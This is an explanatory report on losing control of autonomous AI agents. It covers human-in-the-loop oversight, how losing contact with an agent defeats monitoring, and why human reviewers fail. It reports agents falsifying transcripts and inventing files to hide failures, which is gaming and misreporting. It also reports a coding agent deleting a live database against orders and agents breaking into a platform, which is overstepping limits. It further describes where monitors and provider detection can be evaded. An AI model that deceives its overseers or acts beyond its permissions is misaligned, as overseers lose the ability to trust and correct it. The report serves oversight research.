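# Loss of control in autonomous AI systems: why human-in-the-loop oversight becomes infeasible and what remains when it does

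## What is loss of control, and what does a human in the loop do?

In AI safety, loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised this worry when it concerned only hypothetical machines. Today it also concerns AI agents, which companies and governments already use, and some of which may come to run for days or weeks with little human contact. The usual answer is to keep a person involved who approves what the system does or at least watches it. This assumes that the person can see what the system is doing and that their instructions still reach it.

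An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions with tools, software or machines. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot. Somebody reads a chatbot's text before anything follows from it, whereas an agent deletes the file, sends the email or transfers the money itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, points out that an agent's failures can therefore do harm before anyone can step in. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for it.

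### In, on and out of the loop

A company might use an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads each bill, checks it against the order and sends the money. The company can run it at three settings.

With a human in the loop, the agent prepares a payment, but no money moves until a clerk looks at it and presses a button. With a human on the loop, the agent pays by itself while the clerk follows the payments on a screen and can cancel one or halt them all. With the human out of the loop, the agent pays through the night with nobody watching, and the clerk learns in the morning what it did.

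In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is causal, though the words "in" and "on" suggest proximity. A process with a human in the loop cannot produce a result without them, whereas a process with a human on the loop runs anyway, and they can change its course. If the clerk goes to lunch, the bills pile up in the first case, and the agent keeps paying them in the second. Baum and Laux note that a well-known scale of automation treats this difference as just another step. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. An inattentive clerk costs the company a late fee at level five and possibly the payment itself at level six.

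One person can hold several of these positions at once, because oversight is set for each action rather than for the agent as a whole. The company might require approval for any payment above $10,000, have the clerk watch the smaller ones, and let reminder emails go out without review.

Baum and Laux also define "on the loop" more broadly than most people do. They include the clerk who reads the log the next morning, since that clerk can still correct how the agent behaves from then on. They also include a manager who sets limits in advance, such as a list of approved suppliers, but only if the manager can look at how the agent behaves in use and revise the limits. They consider a limit that nobody can revisit to be part of the design. By this standard, while an agent is out of reach, no one is overseeing it through its limits, however good those limits are.

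Practice seems to be moving toward less direct human involvement. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, planned to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

### What the person contributes

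The most obvious thing companies would give up by removing the human from the loop is a veto. The clerk can refuse a payment, and at the first setting can refuse it before any harm is done.

A veto is of little use without context, and the clerk often knows things the agent doesn't. The clerk may know that the supplier is in a dispute with the company, or that the director who ordered the goods left last week. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which agents make most routine decisions and people handle exceptions, high-risk cases and cases that need contextual judgement.

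The clerk can also catch problems that nobody anticipated. An operator cannot dispense with the clerk by trying to test the agent on every kind of bad invoice beforehand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that agents are meant to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take or all the ways they might go wrong. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's conduct while it runs. This is the hardest of the clerk's contributions to replace, because a replacement would need to recognise problems that its designers had not thought of.

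Finally, the clerk carries responsibility. If the payment was wrong, the person who approved it can be asked why. This part of the job comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the human's role is to authorise grave actions, while Mitchell and colleagues trace the duty to prevent accidents to aviation. Some places require human responsibility by law. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* worked on defence surveillance in a country that requires it for lethal decisions, so the person could not be moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop", however good the technology.

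A clerk who approves every payment without reading it is still in the loop, since no money moves without the clerk's approval, but Baum and Laux do not count this as oversight. Under their definition, an overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risk substantially. They admit it is difficult to say how much reduction is enough.

### Deviation and loss of control

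The term "loss of control" has no settled meaning, as people who write about it often complain. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date". It can refer to anything from a chatbot getting around one of its own restrictions to human extinction.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, sort this range into three degrees. Deviation does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and has the highest possible severity, as with extinction. To set the boundaries, they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They then rated each scenario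 by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm). The upper limit for deviation is about $1.4 billion of damage, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for counting a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

This method has a weakness that matters for agents. Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart has no place for harm that is small but unstoppable, or enormous but over in a second.

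*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control without reference to money. Control is lost when a system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". Suppose the invoice agent starts paying the wrong supplier, continues after the clerk orders it to stop, and sends $40,000 before the bank freezes the account. The company has lost control of its agent by the Institute's definition, but under Apollo's dollar threshold the incident is only a tiny deviation.

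Official definitions also disagree about which cases count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues discuss a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This plausibly fits the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report would exclude the incident because it required that there be no clear path to regaining control, and regaining control of the agent was simple. The 2026 edition is similarly strict, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

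A government deciding when to declare an emergency has good reason to want a damage threshold in dollars. An operator dealing with a runaway agent more urgently needs to know whether anyone can still control it. For the operator, deviation is behaviour outside the operator's intent that can still be contained. Loss of control is the state in which the operator can no longer direct, correct or stop the agent, and containment is very hard or impossible, regardless of how much damage the agent does.

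### How control goes

Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss, the AI system undermines human control, for instance by giving false reports of what it has done or by resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people stop exercising control they still formally have. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes passive loss to factors such as competitive pressure and strong trust in AI systems' decisions.

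The invoice agent could cause either an active or a passive loss of control. If it ignores the stop order, the loss is active. The passive version is easier to imagine. The agent makes no mistakes for a year, the clerk stops checking its work, and the company moves the clerk to another department. When something does go wrong, the stop button works, but nobody wants to press it because nobody remembers how to pay the bills by hand. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a company that can switch off its agent but cannot then pay its suppliers has lost control.

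Active loss requires more of the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for it: the system must be capable of undermining control, it must tend to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. Operators have the most direct control over the third condition. In February 2026, the report judged that no existing system was capable enough to meet the first, but agents have improved quickly since then, so that judgement is becoming outdated.

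An operator can lose an agent by three main routes:

- **Misalignment.** The agent pursues something other than what its operator intended, as when an invoice agent trained to keep the queue short pays doubtful bills to clear them.
- **Adversarial exploitation.** An outsider redirects the agent by tampering with its inputs, messages or memory, and in the worst case captures it outright.
- **Failures among interacting agents.** Each agent works as designed but the combination does not, as when a supplier's agent sends reminders and the customer's agent pays each one as a new bill.

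The evidence for the three is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes attacks with planted instructions as particularly difficult to defend against, but finds little evidence so far of failures among interacting agents in real deployments. Solving misalignment would not prevent every failure, even for an agent that works alone and is not under attack. Stix and colleagues expect that occasional malfunctions would still happen, because they are difficult to rule out in advance.

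### Oversight as a control loop

A control loop diagram from safety engineering shows where each of these failures occurs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes the diagram from a method long used in safety-critical industries, which treats an accident as a breakdown in the loop. The loop has four steps. A sensor reports what the system is doing. A controller, here a human, compares the report with their own understanding of the system and judges whether to intervene. If they decide to, they send a command. The system acts on the command, and the sensor reports the result.

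In the invoice case, the sensor is the payment log. The clerk reads it, decides that the payment to the wrong supplier must stop, and sends a stop command. The agent halts, and the log shows no further payments. Each step can fail by itself. The log may be late, incomplete or false. The clerk may misread it because they misunderstand what the agent is trying to do, which is how misalignment escapes notice. In passive loss of control, the judging step has weakened. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also distinguishes cases where the right command never reaches the system from cases where it arrives but the system does not respond as it should. These look the same to the clerk, but the first calls for a better connection, while the second may mean that control of the agent itself is gone.

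Human oversight can fail because of timing even when every part of the loop works. Barrett and colleagues count a command as unsafe in itself if it is given too late, or kept up for too long or too short a time. They expect this to be especially difficult when the AI is much faster than the human. A clerk who needs a minute to judge a payment cannot react in time to an agent that makes fifty a minute. The clerk has to predict what the agent will do, and the prediction may well be poor because the system is so complex.

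Two of the four steps, the report and the command, are messages between the agent and the person. Barrett and colleagues assume that both will usually go over ordinary network connections, where delays, limited bandwidth and transmission errors can disrupt either one. An operator has contact with an agent when the connection works well enough for the operator to see what the agent is doing and get instructions to it in time to matter. Without contact, the clerk can still judge and the agent can still pay, but the clerk has no information to base a judgement on and can't get an instruction to the agent in time.

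## Why does losing contact with an agent defeat most monitoring?

Some operators may come to prefer having no connection to their agent, although most would treat a broken connection as a fault and repair it. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, March 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that certain missions go better without contact, but that an operator who gives up contact also gives up most ways of supervising the agent.

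Ee and colleagues' argument concerns agents that carry out cyberattacks. They define a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent as one that can run an entire operation against a well-defended network for weeks or months without human supervision, and can sustain itself for that long, including by obtaining its own computing power and money. It must at least match ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million, which is roughly the level of a sophisticated criminal group. They chose this threshold because it is where opportunistic attacks give way to campaigns that matter to governments.

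### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some missions reward silence or deniability. If an agent is spying inside a foreign network, the other side could notice any message between the agent and its operator, and might trace it.
2. The operators of such missions will therefore give up regular contact.
3. Most safeguards that people use after releasing an agent need contact.
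4. On these missions, then, most safeguards fail. What remains is mainly an onboard monitor, which runs alongside the agent and checks it without outside help, and fail-safes, which put the agent into a harmless state when a set condition is met.

If operators can't correct much after an agent's release, developers have to get much more right beforehand. Ee and colleagues accept this, and they admit that many of the safeguards they propose are immature or untested.

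Some missions clearly benefit from an agent staying out of contact. Intelligence services have always valued operations that nobody can trace back to them, and governments are openly interested in using agents for such work. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article for policymakers by the report's authors, opens with a March 2026 strategy in which the White House promises to adopt AI agents for "network defense and disruption". The claim that most safeguards need contact is also easy to check by going through them one at a time.

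The doubtful premise is that operators will give up contact. No experiment or survey supports it, and Ee and colleagues vary in how strongly they state it, writing in one place that these agents "typically operate without ongoing contact" and in another that they are only "likely" to lack persistent contact. An agent that reports once a day has no persistent contact, but its operator is much better off than one whose agent never reports.

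### When could such agents exist?

Ee and colleagues offered 2028–2030 as a reasonable guess for when these agents become feasible. They based it on a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. They set the bar at one month of expert work, or about 192 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

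time to wait = doubling time × log₂(192 hours ÷ current horizon)

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on software tasks in December 2025. The remaining 4.9 doublings, at about seven months each, would take until late 2028. On cyber tasks, the best horizon in mid-2025 was 1 hour 20 minutes, and the remaining 7.2 doublings, at about eight months each, would take until spring 2030.

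Both doubling times now look too long. The eight-month figure came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose May 2026 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a cyber doubling time of 4.7 months and reported that two newer models had exceeded even that trend. It also derived a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from the results of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. At these rates and from the same starting points, software would reach the one-month mark in the second half of 2027 and cyber in the first half of 2028. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research measured a cyber horizon of about three hours for models of early 2026, doubling every 5.7 months, which would put cyber at the one-month mark at the end of 2028.

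These calculations extrapolate far from little data. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its software suite, and had timed humans on only five of them. The newer doubling times are also for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, while the starting points are for tasks they complete half the time. This mismatch may not matter much, since AISI's earlier estimate of the doubling time was eight months at both success rates.

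A bigger problem is that nobody defends the networks in the tests. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. Ee and colleagues, however, require success against well-defended networks. They also point out that such an agent becomes feasible only when all of its necessary skills are good enough, and the tests behind their estimate do not cover some of those skills, such as staying undiscovered for months. Despite these doubts, the early end of their range now looks more likely than the late end.

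### Who loses contact, and why

Operators lose contact with much simpler systems too, usually against their will. A jammer can drown out a drone's radio link with noise. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, the report of a NATO research workshop, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) expected most mobile platforms to suffer connection problems or forced losses of connection, and agents in fixed buildings to have the least trouble. Even a short gap can matter for a moving system. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres in ninety seconds without a link. The operator cannot easily plan around the gap, because an adversary decides when it starts and will tend to pick a bad moment.

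Delays caused by distance are more predictable. Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get there. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, its signals took about eleven minutes to reach Earth, and the descent lasted only about seven. By the time controllers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the surface for about four minutes, so nobody could have steered it down from Earth. NASA knew this years in advance and built the rover to land by itself.

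In the remaining case, the operator may have a perfect connection to the agent, but nobody outside can supervise it. Many agents depend on a provider, a company that runs the underlying model on its own servers and can watch how customers use it over the internet. But anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on their own machines, and the developers of open-weight models publish theirs. Operators have good reasons to host a model this way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions that no data goes back to the provider, and that the provider cannot change or withdraw the model. For the same reasons, the provider can no longer act as a second overseer, which matters most when the operator is careless or is the one doing harm.

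These causes differ in who, if anyone, can restore contact. An operator who chose silence can end it, provided the agent still listens for messages. A jammed drone may regain its link when it leaves the area or the adversary switches off the jammer. Nobody can shorten the signal delay to Mars. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no provider can resume monitoring the people who run them.

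### What each safeguard needs

An operator who calls an agent "monitored" may mean any of several safeguards, and these do not all rely on the same channel.

| Safeguard | What it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A request from the agent and an answer from a person | The agent waits, or acts without approval |
| Live log review | An up-to-date log from the agent, and a way to send a command back | The operator finds out later, or never |
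| Provider-side detection | The agent's requests passing through the provider's servers | The provider sees nothing |
| Account suspension | An agent that cannot continue without the provider's model | The provider has nothing to suspend |
| Remote update | A connection that can carry new instructions or software to the agent | The agent keeps its flaws |
| Rollback | Access to the systems the agent changed, and a record or backup of their earlier state | The changes stand |

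Approval is unusual in that it fails safely. If the link drops while the invoice agent is waiting for the clerk, the agent pays nobody. But a mission that has to continue can't wait for the link to return, so an operator who expects long silences will remove the approval step before release, leaving the agent without this safeguard when contact is lost.

Provider-side detection and account suspension are unusual because they need neither the operator's cooperation nor a message to the agent. An agent that runs on a provider's model sends the provider a request for each new step, so it stays in contact with the provider even if its operator doesn't want it to. The provider can read these requests and refuse the next one, which leaves the agent without a model.

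Rollback is the safeguard least affected by delay. A company can still restore a database from a backup a day or two later, but it can't unsend an email, and it may not recover a payment that the recipient has already withdrawn.

The table leaves out some useful controls because they act on what the agent depends on, not on the agent itself. A bank can freeze the account that the invoice agent pays from. An operator who cannot reach an agent may still be able to cancel its passwords or stop renting the computers it runs on. Ee and colleagues discuss restrictions on money and computing power mainly as defences against hostile agents, and leave them out when they list what an operator can still do about its own agents. This omission makes the outlook too bleak for many ordinary agents. It is fairer for the agents in their definition, since an agent that can obtain its own money and computing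 power no longer depends on what its operator can cut off.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that somebody was using its Claude models to break into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group went after about 30 targets, including large technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, performing several operations per second at its peak.

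In the ten days after it detected the campaign, Anthropic worked out its extent, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The attackers had already gone unnoticed for long enough to get the campaign going. Still, Anthropic could act against them without knowing where they were and without their consent, because every step Claude took had passed through Anthropic's servers.

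Provider-side detection is less dependable than this suggests. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular, explains that each request looked like ordinary security work on its own, so detection depended on examining the sequence of requests. A single provider may also see only part of a campaign, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see what people do with other companies' models.

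If the same group had run a model on its own machines, neither Anthropic nor any other provider would have had requests to read or accounts to ban. The targets might still have noticed the intrusions, since self-hosting doesn't hide an agent from the people whose network it is in. But each target would have had to deal with its own intruder, and no company could have stopped the whole campaign at its source.

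The group accepted the risk of using an American company's model, presumably because it had nothing as good that it could host itself. That reason has since weakened. In AISI's simulated attacks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, two months after it caught the campaign. AISI put the lag between open and closed models on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which tracks this gap, put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. If these estimates are right, a provider can cut people off from a new level of cyber capability for about half a year before they can get roughly the same capability from a model that no provider controls.

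### Damage before anyone can intervene

An agent out of contact can go on being wrong for much longer than one with a good connection, even though it may be no more likely to go wrong. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security think tank, Scharre (2016) treats how long a failure can continue as central to the risk of any autonomous system. He defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do, if it failed, before a human operator could correct it.

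The harm a failure causes depends on how hazardous the task is, how fast the system works, and how long the failure goes on before somebody corrects it. A faulty toaster does less harm than a faulty car, and a car on a closed track does less than the same car in a crowded street. A human in the loop can halt a failing system before its next task. With a human on the loop, the failure continues until the person's command gets through. With nobody in contact, it continues until the task ends or someone discovers the results. Scharre's example is a household thermostat, whose owner finds out how it performed when they get home.

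Scharre gives no formula, but a rough one for the worst case would be:

damage potential = harm per action × actions per second × seconds until correction × number of identical agents

An agent that acts once every two seconds and has contact with its operator once a day performs 43,200 actions between contacts. If it starts failing just after a contact, all 43,200 may be wrong before anyone knows. If the failure starts at a random moment, the average is 21,600. Hourly contact reduces the worst case to 1,800 actions, and contact every minute reduces it to 30. Claude acted faster than this at the peak of the 2025 campaign, when it performed several operations per second.

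The formula includes the number of identical agents because copies share their flaws. Scharre warns that a software fault in one weapon is likely to be in every other weapon of the same type, so a military has to consider the damage if they all fail together. A hundred copies of the agent above could perform 4.32 million faulty actions in a day. Sending out extra copies as a backup gives an operator little protection against a fault in the model itself, because the backups have the same fault.

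The formula assigns the same harm to every action, but most of an agent's actions are things like opening a file, and 43,200 of them might do almost no damage. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database does all its damage in two seconds. Only requiring approval beforehand or blocking deletion would prevent this, however frequent the contact. Daily review also requires someone to read the whole log, and at five seconds an entry, 43,200 entries take 60 hours.

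A weapon can do no more damage once it runs out of ammunition, and Scharre counts the size of that supply as part of the weapon's damage potential. Operators can give software agents a similar limit. If the invoice agent may make at most 200 payments between contacts, the worst case is 200 wrong payments, however fast it works and however long the clerk is away.

### Is the silence necessary?

A Mars rover loses contact because of physical limits, whereas a spying agent loses it because its operator chooses to limit communication. Ee and colleagues call most of the usual monitoring infeasible on covert missions, but they also describe the operator as trading oversight for stealth. The operator could instead accept a higher chance of discovery or abandon the mission. "Infeasible" here therefore means only that the monitoring is incompatible with the mission as the operator has designed it.

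Their prediction could still be right, because an intelligence service that badly wants the information may well make the trade even if it doesn't have to. Ee and colleagues distinguish independent agents from agents whose operators keep supervising them. They expect pressure toward independence even among the supervised agents, because human involvement makes an operation easier to trace to its operator.

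The 2025 campaign is some evidence against them. The group behind it had strong reasons to stay hidden but still kept people in the loop. According to Anthropic, people did an estimated 10 to 20% of the work, and the agents needed their approval at the most important points, such as before moving from scouting a target to attacking it. People were needed partly to check Claude's findings, which it often overstated and sometimes invented. That reason will weaken as models become more reliable, but the need to control escalation will remain. Just Security notes that cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because states could pause, redirect or abort them. A government that sends out an agent it cannot call back gives up that option, which it may value more than a little extra stealth.

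The campaign also shows that contact need not be continuous. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for two to six hours, then a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and deciding what happened next. An agent working this way is out of contact for most of the day, but its operator can still read the log, send an update or roll back a change later. The operator can even approve irreversible actions beforehand if the agent saves them for the next contact and does only reversible work until then. By Baum and Laux's standard, a diligent operator with daily contact would presumably still count as an overseer.

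An agent can't save a decision for later when the decision is urgent, such as when a drone is about to hit something. Contact can also work in only one direction. An operator who can send commands but receives no reports could stop the agent, but would not know when to. One of the fail-safes that Ee and colleagues propose is a kill switch, which the operator triggers by sending a command. If no message can reach the agent, the kill switch won't work, and fewer options remain than they suggest.

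For these middle cases, Kott and colleagues at the NATO workshop wanted designers to build any function that relies on a link around the connection it will really have, taking into account how long decisions can wait and how accurate they must be. They left open whether agents that need a stable link are worth deploying where the link is unreliable.

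## Can people oversee an agent when the link is open?

An operator in contact with an agent can see what it is doing and tell it to stop, but may not do so. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control". The operator has to keep pace with the agent, get through what it produces, understand it, and still be paying attention when something goes wrong, and any of these can fail even when the connection is perfect.

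### Speed

An agent that doesn't need approval keeps working while its overseer notices something odd, opens the log, works out what happened and perhaps phones a colleague who has the authority to stop the run. A quick team might do this in an hour, which can be too long. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that published a harmful software package on the internet. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time.

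Speed is not always the main problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took almost 13 hours to get from a single machine to high-level access across several groups of machines. Someone on duty could have stepped in many times, but it was a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

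Requiring approval removes the race altogether, because the agent waits for an answer. The reviewer then has to deal with the number of requests.

### Volume

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each asks for approval 20 times an hour. A single reviewer receives 1,000 requests an hour, which leaves 3.6 seconds for each, without a break. In general:

seconds per request = 3,600 × reviewers ÷ (agents × requests per agent per hour)

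A reviewer who needs 30 seconds to judge a request can handle 120 an hour, which is as many as six agents produce. The company would need at least nine reviewers for its 50 agents, and more if the requests come in bursts. With only one reviewer, the agents would get 120 answers an hour and work at about an eighth of their full speed. That would put pressure on the reviewer to skim and on the company to let the agents do more without asking.

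People seem to be less involved in agents' work as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex ones. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

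Reviewing the record afterwards removes the time pressure, but there is still too much for people to read unaided. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day study of the Hugging Face attack, carried out at OpenAI. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Hugging Face also used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimated that this took hours instead of the days its usual methods would have needed. At this scale, people can oversee agents only with the help of other AI systems, and those systems' mistakes carry over into the oversight.

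Spot checks are likely to miss rare failures. Anthropic's review of its own tests found serious trouble in six of 141,006 runs. A person who read a random 1% of those runs, about 1,400, would have had a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

### Comprehension

A reviewer with plenty of time may still not understand a request. The invoice agent's requests are mostly easy to judge, since the clerk sees a supplier, an amount and an order to compare them with. But if the agent asks to merge two supplier records, the clerk needs to know which other programs use those records and whether the merge can be undone. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a reviewer has to judge each request as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and its current state. The information needed is scattered across the agent's written reasoning, the tools it chose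 and its exchanges with other programs. The reviewer may not be able to find out even something as simple as why the agent changed its plan.

People cope by taking shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are sensible with a reliable agent, but they fail without warning when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover a fault.

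The record may also be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for instance by inventing files. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The cases it noticed were all small trials, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the software that scored their test rather than people. But a false transcript still misleads anyone who reads it, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful forgeries.

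### Attention

Approval fatigue sets in when people have approved so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A clerk with automation bias reads a request, has doubts, and approves it anyway because the agent is usually right.

Both habits develop because things usually go well. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a clerk who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time and gets through the queue fastest. Nothing discourages the habit until a harmful request arrives, looking much like the others. Drawing on psychology, Mitchell and colleagues add that people make routine decisions quickly and by rule of thumb, and find it hard to switch to slow, careful thinking in the middle of a task.

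Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of its permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show whether users review the requests carefully, because those they accepted may all have deserved approval. Testing their attention requires planting requests that they should refuse.

Anthropic has published the results of such an experiment, which the software developer Simon Willison describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, so around 910 let it through. Anthropic also estimated that its "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in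 place of the user, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode at the time. Paid testers probably have less to lose than people working on their own files, so real users may well do better. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss 59% of them.

A fatigued reviewer also adds very little to an automated one. By Anthropic's figures, auto mode lets through 11% of dangerous commands. If a person as inattentive as the testers then had to approve everything auto mode passed, and the two made their mistakes independently, 9.5% of the dangerous commands would still get through (0.11 × 0.864). A person who carefully examined a few requests might add much more, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

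### How people supervise a coding agent

People who use agents a lot seem to stop approving every step. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions, some of them in Claude Code, where the company can follow entire sessions. It timed each turn from when Claude started working until Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that it partly reflects growing trust among heavy users. Even 45 minutes is much shorter than the weeks or months that Ee and colleagues have in mind for autonomous cyber agents.

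At that time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default, though users could switch on full auto-approval. New users did this in about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. A beginner who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. A more experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong, moving from in the loop to on the loop. This could easily be better supervision, since the user can focus on the few moments that need attention. The stakes are also usually low enough to allow it. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's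 models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, although Claude made that judgement and could see only one action at a time.

The interruption figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or correct it (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Much of this is ordinary teamwork and has little to do with preventing harm. Nobody knows how many interruptions there should have been, so a user who interrupts 9% of turns might be catching nearly every serious mistake or hardly any. The experiment with planted commands doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it tested whether people refuse a request, not whether they step in unasked.

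The comparison of auto-approval rates covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, in which case experience explains less of the difference in rates than it appears to.

Product defaults have since moved in the same direction as users. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026, and by October it was also the default in Claude Science, according to the company's release notes (Anthropic, 2026). New users now start with an AI reviewer instead of a stream of approval requests. Regulation has been slower to adjust. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act ill-suited to agents that work largely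 without people.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Selective supervision works only if the user can tell when something is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that working with agents makes people worse at noticing problems.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that to take over from a machine, a person must know the work, recognise what is unusual and have an up-to-date picture of the situation. People keep these abilities by doing the work, and the better the machine becomes, the less practice they get. They are left with the rare failures that the machine can't handle, which tend to be the hardest cases. For example, a clerk hired after an agent has taken over invoice checking may never learn to spot a forgery at a glance, as someone who had checked invoices by hand for ten years might.

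Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train and evaluate agents using signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, they argue, training could favour agents that produce smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next users even less careful. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever users' approval doesn't reflect good judgement.

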